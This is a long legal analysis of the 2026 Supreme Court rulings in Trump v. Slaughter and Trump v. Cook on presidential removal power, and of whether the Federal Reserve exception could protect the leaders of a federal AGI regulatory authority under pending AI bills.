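# The Federal Reserve exception to presidential removal power, and whether an AGI authority could claim it

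## Presidential removal and what an AGI authority would be

The President of the United States chooses the people who run federal departments and agencies, usually with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss most of them at any time. For more than a century, Congress made exceptions for agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The President could fire their members only for a sufficient reason. The Supreme Court changed this in two rulings on 29 June 2026. Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President may fire at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Under *Trump v. Cook*, Congress may still protect the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from being fired at will, although they are not judges. This second rule is the Fed exception.

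Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. Several bills now before Congress would give federal officials power to test, delay or shut down the most capable AI systems. Anyone designing a body with such powers must decide whether the President may fire its head over a decision he dislikes. If Congress wants to prevent such firings, it has little existing law to rely on. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, treats the Federal Reserve as the only exception, for now, to the President's power to remove high-level executive officers at will.

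### Why the power to fire is a power to direct

The argument for presidential removal power rests on two clauses in Article II of the Constitution. The vesting clause gives "the executive Power" to a President, and the take-care clause requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Executive power is chiefly the power to carry out the laws, and how much else it includes is a hard question. Neither clause mentions dismissal. Impeachment is the only way of removing an officer that the Constitution mentions, as the Supreme Court acknowledged as early as 1839.

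In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court infers that the President has the power to remove officers. One person cannot carry out all the laws, so the President needs assistants, who use his power and have none of their own. If they could use it against his wishes, the power would no longer rest with him alone, so he must be able to remove them. A related argument is that voters can hold the President responsible for how the government carries out the law only if he controls the people who do it. In the House of Representatives in 1789, James Madison described a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers up to the President, and from the President to the community.

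Suppose a statute gives five commissioners the sole power to decide whether a company may release an AI model. The President cannot sign the permit himself. But if he can dismiss commissioners over their votes and nominate others, he will usually get the decision he wants, often without dismissing anybody, because the commissioners know that he could. The Supreme Court relied on the same mechanism in *Cook*, reasoning that a Federal Reserve governor who could lose office over any perceived misstep would have that in mind when deciding what to say and how to vote. The President's control is still incomplete, because the commissioners must obey the statute, courts can overturn what they do, and the Senate can refuse to confirm replacements.

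Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter* with two colleagues, disputed this inference. She pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on the subject, that the Convention of 1787 did not debate it, and that early writers held a wider range of views than the majority allowed. The majority argued from policy as well as history that Congress can still influence an agency the President cannot control, so independence from the President tends to make the agency defer more to legislators rather than free it from politics. For this point it cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

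The president can fire an official who serves at will at any time, for any reason or none. For-cause protection is a statutory rule that allows dismissal only for a sufficient reason. The usual wording, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Federal Reserve Act uses only the words "for cause". Under either wording, a policy disagreement is not supposed to be enough. When President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the FTC in March 2025, he told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, which is the kind of reason for-cause clauses are meant to exclude. He did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance.

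For-cause protection only stops the President from removing officials already in office because of what they decide, which is less than people often mean by "independence". The President still nominates new members as terms run out, and in many agencies he picks the chair. Trump replaced the FTC's chair on his first day in office, as the statute permitted. An agency's money, staff and right to go to court without the Justice Department's approval depend on other provisions.

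### The law before 2026

The first Congress had to decide how the head of the new Department of Foreign Affairs could be removed. Some members thought the Senate had to agree to a removal, since it had agreed to the appointment. Others thought Congress could decide how removal would work. Madison's group held that the Constitution had already given the power to the President. The House then struck out words that would have made the Secretary "removable by the President", because they suggested that Congress was granting the power, and added a clause that assumed the President already had it. Lawyers call this episode the Decision of 1789. The majority in *Slaughter* reads it as proof that Congress cannot limit the power. The dissent reads it as deciding only that the President had the power, because the House never considered whether a statute could restrict it.

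*Myers v. United States* (1926) began when President Wilson fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required. The Court held that Congress could not require the Senate's consent for the President to remove an executive officer of this kind. Chief Justice Taft's opinion described the President's control over his subordinates in sweeping terms, but the statute did not require cause for removal.

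The Court ruled on such a clause nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Roosevelt had fired an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving a reason. It held unanimously that Congress could protect the commissioners, because the FTC's duties were mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and it used no executive power. In the Court's view, the FTC investigated for Congress and advised courts on remedies, so it answered to them. The Court conceded in 1988 that this description was doubtful even for 1935, but it remained the legal basis for independent agencies for ninety years.

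The Court declined to extend *Humphrey's Executor* in two later cases. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), which concerned a regulator of auditors, it held that Congress may not place two layers of for-cause protection between the President and an officer. In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it held that Congress may not give for-cause protection to the sole head of an agency with significant executive power.

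By then, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Court let Congress protect only two kinds of official from removal. The first was a member of an expert commission without substantial executive power. The second was an "inferior officer", meaning one who works under a superior other than the President, if that officer had limited duties and made no policy. *Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and kept only that decision's remark that an agency with no executive power need not fall under the President's removal power. It did not decide whether Congress can still protect inferior officers. This could matter for AI, because the head of a testing office inside a department may well be one.

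### The Federal Reserve

Congress created the Federal Reserve System in 1913, after a series of financial panics, and restructured it in 1933 and 1935. It has twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks, owned by the commercial banks in their regions, and above them a Board of Governors in Washington, whose seven members the President nominates and the Senate confirms. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so one seat normally falls vacant every two years, and a President who waits for terms to end fills two in four years. The President may remove a governor only "for cause". The Federal Open Market Committee decides on interest rates, and its voting members are the seven governors and five of the twelve regional bank presidents, none of whom the President appoints. Congress does not control the Fed's budget either, which the Supreme Court in *Cook* counted as part of the Fed's distance from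 ordinary politics.

### What the government already has for AI

No federal agency today licenses AI models. The closest thing to a specialized body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests advanced models by agreement with their developers and cannot forbid a release.

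The administration has so far kept to voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order explicitly says that the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 29 September, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President, who has ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI. The accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that signing was voluntary and that the accord seems to have no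 legal force.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that reports to the President and his chief of staff. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes its job as coordination rather than regulation, with a report due within 120 days on the risks of AI and the government's proper role. The Force has almost none of the Federal Reserve's independence, since the President created it by announcement and can end it the same way. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, whose for-cause protection from removal ended with *Slaughter*.

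### Five forms an AGI authority could take

For this legal question, an AGI authority is a federal body that Congress creates, with power over the most capable AI systems. Five forms need separate treatment because they differ in their powers and in who chooses their leaders, the features that mattered to the Court.

A *licensing body* makes binding rules, grants or refuses permits to train or release models, and penalizes violations. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would come close to creating one. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical,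 biological or radiological weapons. Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but the scheme is weaker than a true license because a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Other proposals would create powers to stop AI systems or punish their operators. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train, and an operator that offers such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. *Senate AI bill would let Washington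 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a draft with a power to block unsafe models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated its own draft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that this draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, but only with a judge's approval. Because judges have life tenure, the draft would make the decision somewhat independent without protecting any regulator from removal.

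Under both House bills, the President could fire the person in charge, because the bills give the new powers to existing departments, and the Secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security and the director of the NSA all serve at his pleasure. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework that would instead put AI licensing under an independent oversight body. In September 2026, the same two senators were pressing for a vote on their current AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

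The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would not create a licensing system. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier requirements for larger developers. An agency that enforced those duties would still give orders to private companies, so for the removal question it should be treated like the licensing body.

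An *evaluation institute* tests models, investigates and reports, but cannot issue orders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already works this way, under a Secretary of Commerce whom the President can dismiss. A purer example is the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board proposed in the ROOT CAUSE Act, a House Republican bill with a Democratic co-sponsor. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* explains that the board would look for the causes of major incidents and recommend remedies, but could not regulate or enforce, and that nobody would face liability based on its findings. Its members would need a majority vote to open an investigation. The board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose director serves at will, so the bill is a model for an institute's powers but not its independence. An institute's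 role can easily expand, as Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 shows. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that NIST would write safety standards and that government and outside experts would test models continuously, which an institute could do. But developers would also have to pass audits before release, and an institute could not enforce that requirement.

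A *public AGI project* builds or runs frontier AI systems for the government. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one in November 2024, modeled on the Manhattan Project. It would probably belong to the Energy Department, which has national laboratories, or the Defense Department, and the President can dismiss the head of either. Congress could instead give the project an independent board, but a court would then have to accept that the President may not choose who runs a system with obvious military uses.

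A *chartered AI corporation* is a company that Congress sets up by statute, with private shareholders or members who choose some or all of the directors. None of the AI bills just described takes this form. The best model is the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816 and which had 25 directors. According to the Supreme Court in *Cook*, the President appointed and could remove five of them, while the other twenty answered only to private stockholders. If an AI corporation followed that plan, the President could appoint and remove only a minority of its directors. A federal charter does not by itself give a corporation power over AI companies. Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts of America have federal charters, as the Supreme Court observed in *Slaughter*, and neither has that power.

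*Fed-housed AI powers* are powers over AI that Congress assigns to the Federal Reserve itself. The officials in charge already have for-cause protection and a Supreme Court ruling that supports it. None of the pending bills above tries this. In an interview about the Super Intelligence Force, Clayton cited the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as examples, but El Cronista reports that he was talking about how financial regulators had worked out risk models with the industry. He was not proposing to give the Fed a new job or discussing its protection from dismissal.

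### The question

The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the prospects for any of this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate, and report that party leaders have not yet agreed on whether AI should have its own committee. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, finds bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and a President has a further reason to veto a statute that limits his own power to fire. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House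 and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. An AGI authority with protected leaders therefore probably needs either a good number of Republican votes or a different President.

Suppose Congress creates an AGI authority in one of the five forms and lets the President dismiss its leaders only for cause. A President then fires one of them over a policy disagreement, and the official sues. Would a court uphold the for-cause clause on the ground that the Supreme Court used for the Federal Reserve?

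An evaluation institute might be able to keep leaders protected from removal without the Fed exception, because it exercises no executive power. A licensing body could not make that argument, since it gives orders to private companies and punishes those that disobey. For its leaders, the Fed exception is the obvious argument to try.

If the authority lost the case, it would probably still exist. When the Court finds a removal clause unconstitutional, it has usually struck only that clause and left the rest of the statute in force, a practice that a footnote in *Slaughter* mentions with approval. If Congress had granted sweeping powers over AI because it trusted an independent board to use them, people whom the President can fire would then hold those same powers.

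## Which powers count as executive power

An AGI authority needs the Fed exception only if it exercises executive power, because the rule in *Slaughter* covers only agencies that do. The Supreme Court declined to define executive power fully because it thought the FTC plainly exercised it. It did give a sufficient condition: an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a "congressional mandate against private parties". The Congressional Research Service relies on the same sentence in its advice to Congress on the ruling.

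An agency's structure does not exempt it under this test. No more than three of the FTC's five members may belong to one party, and they serve seven-year terms, but the Court considered only what they do. The amount of executive power also seems not to matter, because the Court rejected the idea that a power can be partly executive and left open an exception only for an agency that exercises "no part" of the executive power. An AGI authority that spent 90% of its budget on research and 10% on enforcing rules would probably fall under the President's removal power.

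### The FTC's three executive powers

The FTC makes rules that bind companies. For example, Congress has told it to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices and left it to decide which practices those are. The FTC also decides how websites must verify a parent's consent before collecting a child's data. In 1935 the Supreme Court described such work as helping Congress fill in the details of a law. The Court now calls it executive, because the agency is carrying out an instruction Congress has already given and has wide discretion in how to do so, which courts largely cannot review. The Court relied on *INS v. Chadha* (1983) and *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). In *Chadha* it had accepted that an agency's rules can look like legislation, but held that an agency regulating private conduct under authority from Congress uses executive power. In *Bowsher* it had called interpreting a law in order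 to implement it the "very essence" of execution.

The FTC also decides cases itself. It investigates a business, hears the case in-house and issues an order, and the business may have to obey or face penalties before any court considers the matter. This looks like a judge's work, and in 1935 the Court called it quasi-judicial. In *Slaughter* the Court called it executive, with the brief explanation that *Seila Law* had already counted the power to issue final decisions in such proceedings as executive. The dissent quotes a fuller reason from *Arlington v. FCC* (2013): an agency in the executive branch is not a court, so when it applies the law to somebody it can only be exercising executive power.

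The third power is to sue companies in federal court on behalf of the United States. The FTC chooses its remedies, and the sums can be very large, as in a case against Amazon that ended in 2025 with a $2.5 billion judgment. Here the Court relied on *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), where it reasoned that a lawsuit is the ultimate remedy for a breach of the law, and that the Constitution makes the President, not Congress, responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out. Deciding which violations to pursue, and how aggressively, is part of that responsibility.

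The majority did not say whether any one of these powers would have been enough by itself. But it gave separate reasons for calling each of them executive, so an agency with only one would have little basis for arguing that it holds no executive power.

### Bodies that only investigate and inform

Part III-B of the majority opinion, which Justice Clarence Thomas did not join, describes what may fall outside the rule. The Supreme Court accepts that Congress can create offices without "executive or even sovereign power". It again relies mainly on *Buckley*, which concerned the Federal Election Commission. There the Court distinguished the commission's power to sue from its powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which it saw as helping Congress make laws, much as a congressional committee does. A committee can hold hearings, demand documents and publish a report, but it cannot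 fine a company for breaking a safety rule. The US Commission on Civil Rights, which studies problems and advises on them, is a body of this kind.

But some investigations are executive. In the same opinion, the Court described both the FTC's investigative and prosecutorial powers as "quintessentially executive". The difference seems to lie in the investigation's purpose. An official who checks whether a company has broken a rule has begun to enforce it, unlike one who studies an industry because Congress wants a report.

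Even the second kind of work may be less safe than Part III-B suggests. The dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies that the ruling may bring under the President's control. That board investigates chemical disasters and makes recommendations, but it cannot regulate or fine anybody. The majority did not respond to the example. If the dissenters are right about it, the AI investigations board proposed in the ROOT CAUSE Act could not count on protection either.

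### An AGI authority, power by power

Suppose Congress requires developers to keep the risk of catastrophe from their models acceptably low, and tells an AGI authority to work out what that means. *Safety rules* made under that statute would be executive for the same reason as the FTC's rules on deceptive practices. Congress could leave the authority less discretion by writing more of the standard itself, for instance by setting the amount of computing power above which the rules apply. But the authority would still be interpreting a law in order to implement it, which the Court in *Bowsher* called the essence of execution.

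The FTC does not issue permits to train or release a model, so *Slaughter* does not mention anything quite like them. But a permit decision is close to the FTC's in-house orders, because it is an agency's final decision about what one company may do, with a penalty for going ahead regardless. In his concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch cites the Federal Communications Commission's control of broadcast licenses as an example of the broad powers that agencies hold. Sotomayor lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, among the bodies that will probably become purely executive, and nothing in the majority opinion exempts it. That commission is the nearest existing model for AI licensing, because its experts decide whether a private company may operate a technology that could kill many people.

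Whether *inspections* count as executive power depends on their purpose. Inspectors who visit a data center to check whether the operator is complying with its permit are enforcing the law. If they go to learn how developers store model weights, so that Congress can decide whether to legislate, their work is closer to that of a congressional committee's staff.

A *shutdown order* is the clearest example of executive power. The Supreme Court stressed that the FTC can make a company comply first and go to court later, and an emergency order to switch off an AI system would work the same way. Anthropic's draft law avoids this by requiring a judge's approval before the government blocks a model. But someone in the government must still decide to ask the judge, and the Court places the discretion to seek relief from a court "at the very core of executive authority".

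*Fines* are executive whether the authority imposes them itself, after deciding the case in-house, or sues for them in court. It might often have to sue, because the Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury trial.

A licensing body would have most or all of these powers, and any one of them would probably be enough to make its leaders removable at will. Congress might try to separate out the judging by creating a tribunal to hear developers' appeals and protecting only its members from removal. The Court left open whether Congress may protect judges of specialized courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. In 1958 it upheld protection for members of the War Claims Commission, which only decided claims for compensation. An AI appeals tribunal might therefore keep its protection, but the people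 who write the rules and issue the permits would not.

### When a test result blocks a release

Testing models and publishing the results is not in itself an executive power, because it does not order anyone to do anything. Customers may choose to leave a company after a bad report, but the report does not require them to.

The legal analysis changes if the law attaches consequences to the institute's findings. Suppose a statute forbids the release of any model that the institute rates as dangerous. The institute's lawyers would argue that it only finds a fact, and that Congress imposed the ban. *Bowsher* is a serious obstacle. Under the budget law in that case, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, calculated the spending cuts the law required and reported them to the President, who had to order them. The Court found that the Comptroller General exercised executive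 power because he had to interpret the statute and judge the facts, and because his conclusions were binding. An institute would do much the same if it had to decide whether a model gives "serious" help to somebody building a biological weapon, and its answer determined whether the company could release the model.

If an institute took over the NSA's job under the American AI Security Act, its "recommendations" would in effect be permits, whatever Congress called them.

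No court has yet ruled, in light of *Slaughter*, on arrangements that fall between a report and an automatic ban. If a statute required the Secretary of Commerce to consider the institute's findings but left the decision to him, the institute would probably stay outside the rule, because an official whom the President can fire would make the binding choice. If the Secretary could depart from the findings only in rare circumstances, a court might conclude that the institute was in effect making the decision. Compulsory access to models raises a similar doubt. A power to demand a model need not be executive, since congressional committees demand documents too. But an institute that sued a developer for refusing would be using the power that *Buckley* reserved for the executive.

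It also matters whom the institute serves. The Supreme Court says that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". An institute that mainly advised the Commerce Department or tested models for the military would be helping the President do his job, so he would have a strong claim to choose his own advisers.

### A project that regulates nobody

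The Court described carrying out a mandate against private parties as one way of exercising executive power, but did not say it was the only way. Lawyers for a public AGI project could say that it carries out no such mandate, since it would run the government's own systems and might never issue a rule or penalize a company. That would not settle whether the project exercises executive power.

The nearest precedent concerns the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government corporation that Congress created in 1933 to improve navigation, control floods and generate electricity on the Tennessee River. Its statute also required it to operate the government's properties at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, in the interests of national defense, including a dam and nitrate plants that could supply ingredients for explosives in a war. An AGI project would likewise own equipment with both civilian and military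 uses.

In March 1938 President Roosevelt held three days of hearings on the TVA's chairman, Arthur Morgan, and then dismissed him. *Transmittal to Congress of the Record of the Removal of the Chairman* (Roosevelt, 1938) gave his reasons and included an opinion of the Attorney General on his power to remove TVA directors for cause. Morgan sued for his salary and for a declaration that the removal was unlawful. In *Morgan v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, Judge Simons (1940) ruled against him for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. *Humphrey's Executor*, decided five years earlier, would have helped Morgan if the TVA had resembled the FTC. The court found that the TVA's work was mainly executive. The TVA built dams, produced power and managed public property, but unlike the FTC it did not judge disputes.

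*Morgan* weakens the argument for making a public AGI project independent, because the court treated the TVA's lack of regulatory work as a reason the President could remove its director. In 1940 an agency that gave orders to private companies could be independent, but one that ran power stations answered to the President. *Slaughter* has ended that independence for regulators without changing the President's control over agencies like the TVA. *Morgan* is a limited precedent, though. It comes from an appeals court, and the TVA's statute had no ordinary for-cause clause. The statute allowed Congress to remove a director by a resolution of both houses, and Morgan argued unsuccessfully that this implied the President could not. The court therefore did not have to decide whether an explicit for-cause clause would have been valid.

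*Myers* supports the same conclusion with more authority. The postmaster in that case managed a public service and regulated nobody, yet the Court treated him as an executive officer. According to the Supreme Court, even Slaughter's lawyers conceded at argument that a postmaster has "purely executive functions". The head of a government computing center is hard to distinguish from a postmaster. The project's best remaining argument is that it acts like a private owner and governs no one. That argument is stronger for a corporation that manages only its own property than for an agency that manages the government's.

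### Defense, foreign affairs and secrets

The Constitution makes the President commander in chief and gives him the leading role in foreign relations. Lawyers call some of his powers in these areas "conclusive and preclusive", meaning that they belong to him alone and Congress may not limit them. An AGI authority could easily interfere with these powers by refusing to let the armed forces use a model, delaying a system the President wanted during a war, or sharing test results with an ally against his wishes.

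Supporters and critics of agency independence agree on much of this. Slaughter's lawyers had suggested that Congress might protect only agencies that do not use such powers. Sotomayor wrote that the Supreme Court could always step in if a law stopped the President from carrying out his duties "in areas like war or foreign affairs", and that *Humphrey's Executor* had never prevented the Court from doing so. A public AGI project that built military systems under a protected board might therefore lose the votes of the three justices most sympathetic to independence.

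Anyone testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon needs classified information. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court said that the President's control over access to such information comes from his role as commander in chief. Even if Congress protected the head of a testing institute from dismissal, a President might therefore try to deny him the information he needed to do the work.

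The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a counterexample. It put the production of American nuclear weapons under a five-member commission whose members had for-cause protection. The arrangement lasted nearly three decades, and no President tested the protection in the Supreme Court. So Congress once thought it could put even this work under protected officials. But the Court's present majority gives little weight to practice that began so late, and although the commission made the weapons, only the President could order their use.

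The war powers objection matters most where the function test leaves doubt. It matters less for a licensing body, which fails that test anyway. The objection would be weak against an evaluation institute that studied commercial chatbots, but an institute that worked mostly on weapons, using secret information, would look more like part of the national security establishment, even if it only wrote reports.

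### The dissenters' case against the line

Sotomayor argued that the majority's idea of executive power is historically wrong. Parliament often limited the English Crown's power to remove even high officials, and some early state constitutions allowed such limits even though they gave "executive power" to a governor. In 1790 Congress put the national debt under a five-member Sinking Fund Commission, and the President could not dismiss two of its members, the Vice President and the Chief Justice, from office. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads in 1887, and from then on it protected the members of a series of regulatory commissions from removal. Presidents from both parties agreed to these protections.

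The Supreme Court majority replied that the President could have taken the Chief Justice off the commission without removing him from the bench. The dissenters pointed out that there is no record of this ever happening, so the example proves little for either side. On the practice since 1887, the majority cited *Chadha*, in which the Court struck down the legislative veto even though Congress had written it into law nearly 300 times over fifty years. The dissenters thought the comparison unfair because the veto had broken explicit rules on how Congress makes laws, while the Constitution has no explicit rule on removal. The dissent is stronger on this dispute than on the first, since the majority has to infer its rule from the structure of the government, but an AGI authority cannot rely on the dissent's argument because the Court has just rejected it.

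The dissent also objected that nobody can tell where the rule stops. If every decision by an agency in the executive branch is executive, it is unclear why the Tax Court might be exempt. The majority answered that *Humphrey's Executor* was even less clear, since judges had disagreed about whether it protected every multimember agency, only those with partisan balance, only those with a little executive power, or only those that matched the FTC of 1935. Slaughter had proposed that courts ask whether Congress's limits on removal were reasonable. The majority thought this would let Congress take the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department out of the President's control. Sotomayor noted that nothing like this had happened in ninety years, and blamed the recent confusion among judges on the Court's interim orders, which are often brief rulings on what happens while a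 lawsuit is pending.

The majority's line is easy to apply to a licensing body. The dissenters' complaint has more force for an evaluation institute with some influence over releases, and for the Federal Reserve itself. The Fed can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, so it looks executive on the function test alone. Thomas argued in *Cook* that this makes the governors' protection unconstitutional. *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains that the majority answered him with the early history of national banks. Because the Fed kept its protection on historical grounds, a licensing body gains little by arguing that it is no more executive than the Fed.

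### Gorsuch on broad rulemaking power

Gorsuch joined the whole majority opinion and added a warning that no other justice signed. In his view, agencies such as the FTC not only carry out laws but also hold much of Congress's power to make laws and much of the courts' power to decide cases, which Congress gave them perhaps because it trusted their independence. Now that the President can fire the agencies' leaders, he controls all of these powers. A company that has displeased the White House might escape action by one agency but then face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. An AGI authority would be one more agency that could act against an AI developer in this way.

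Gorsuch wants the Supreme Court to enforce limits on the power Congress can give agencies. One is the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may leave details to an agency but must make the law itself. Another is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims an extraordinary power must point to a statute that clearly grants it. He also wants Congress, rather than agencies, to define what conduct the government can punish, and judges and juries to decide more of the cases that agencies now decide themselves.

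A statute that told an AGI authority to make whatever rules are necessary for safe AI would be open to challenge on nearly every count. Congress would do better to say that the authority may refuse permission to train a model, to name the dangers that justify a refusal, and to set the penalties itself. Such detail is hard to write for a technology that changes within months, which is the usual reason for leaving these choices to an agency. Even if that detail satisfied Gorsuch on delegation, it would not protect the authority's leaders from removal, because an official who applies a detailed law to a company is still executing it.

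He is also skeptical that experts can take politics out of such decisions. He wrote that making policy almost always means trading one value against another, even when technical experts do it. Deciding how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk is such a trade, and knowledge of AI models does not settle it.

The concurrence also warns that powers are harder to take back than to grant. Congress can grant a power by simple majority, but a President who likes the power will veto a bill that takes it back, so recovering it may require two thirds of both chambers. If a court struck out an AGI authority's for-cause clause, the President would gain control of the authority's powers, and Congress probably could not withdraw them without the President's consent. Developers might also challenge the powers themselves, for example after being refused a permit. Cleary Gottlieb expects companies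 to argue that where protection from removal was central to an agency's design, the agency's powers must be struck down too.

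## The historical tradition of the national banks

Because the Federal Reserve appears to be executive under the function test, its governors' protection under *Cook* rests on history. The United States had national banks outside the President's control almost from the start, and in the majority's view the Fed continues their tradition. AI has no comparable history, so lawyers for an AGI authority would have to show that the banks reflect a principle broad enough to cover AI, or find another early institution that resembles the authority.

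### From a footnote to a holding

The idea first appeared in a footnote to *Seila Law* in 2020. Defenders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had pointed to the Second Bank and the Fed as earlier financial bodies that the President did not control. The Court replied that even if such institutions had a special historical status, the Bureau was nothing like them, because it made rules for whole industries, prosecuted violations and imposed heavy penalties. The Court did not decide whether the Fed had that status. Its description of the Bureau would also fit an AI licensing body fairly well.

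In May 2025 the Court went further in *Trump v. Wilcox*, an interim order that kept two dismissed officials out of office while they sued. One had served on the National Labor Relations Board and the other on the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. They had warned that a ruling against them would endanger the Fed too. The Court answered in one sentence that the Fed is "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the Fed's independence rested on the same ground as that of other agencies, chiefly *Humphrey's Executor*.

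Three months later Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. He accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents she signed before joining the Board. A district court ordered that she stay in office during her lawsuit, and the Supreme Court refused to suspend that order because the President had not given her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. For this case the administration accepted that the governors' protection was constitutional. Only Justice Thomas argued that it was not, and the majority wrote its constitutional reasoning in reply to him.

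Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected in her dissent that the parties had not briefed this question and the lower courts had not considered it. The majority answered that it had heard from outside groups and deliberated for months, and that it saw no reason to leave the public in doubt about the Fed. But neither side in the lawsuit had a reason to attack the history, so the dissenting justices and scholars were the first to test it seriously.

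### Hamilton's fear

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote both majority opinions, builds the argument in four steps:

1. The founders had seen politicians ruin the currency, and feared that it would happen again.
2. They therefore kept the First Bank out of the President's control, and a later Congress did much the same with the Second.
3. The Fed does for the modern economy what those banks did for the early one.
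4. Article II cannot forbid an arrangement that the people who wrote it accepted.

The Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless. In 1780 George Washington wrote to Congress that he was afraid of a mutiny. Congress then chartered the Bank of North America, whose directors answered to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, had this experience in mind when he proposed a new national bank in 1790. He wanted it "under a private not a public Direction". He argued that if people even suspected politicians were running it, its credit would fail when the country most needed it.

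Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule*, an essay from the week after the rulings, counts this among the more thoughtful uses of history in *Cook*, but argues that the Court left out half of what Hamilton wanted. He trusted private directors because they answered to investors who could lose their own money, and the Fed's governors have no such investors. Hamilton also thought the government should be able to check on the bank whenever it saw fit. The charter of 1791 let the Treasury Secretary, whom the President could dismiss, demand statements of the bank's accounts as often as weekly. The essay treats this right of inspection as the nearest founding-era equivalent of the Fed Board's powers. That is a serious point against removal protection for the Board as a supervisor of banks. It matters less for interest rates, because the Secretary could inspect the bank's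 books but not tell it how much to lend.

The essay also disputes the claim that the Bank of North America was in practice the country's first central bank. A central bank serves and oversees other banks, and the country had no other chartered banks when Congress chartered the Bank of North America.

### Who controlled the two banks

Congress chartered the First Bank in 1791 for twenty years, with $10 million in capital. The government took 20% of the shares, and private investors, many of them foreigners, took the rest. The 25 directors answered only to the private stockholders. In 1811, a bill to renew the charter failed by a single vote in each chamber.

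After the financial troubles that followed the War of 1812, even James Madison, who had opposed the First Bank, came to support a national bank. The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, had $35 million in capital, and the government again took 20%. The President appointed five of the 25 directors, which matched the government's share.

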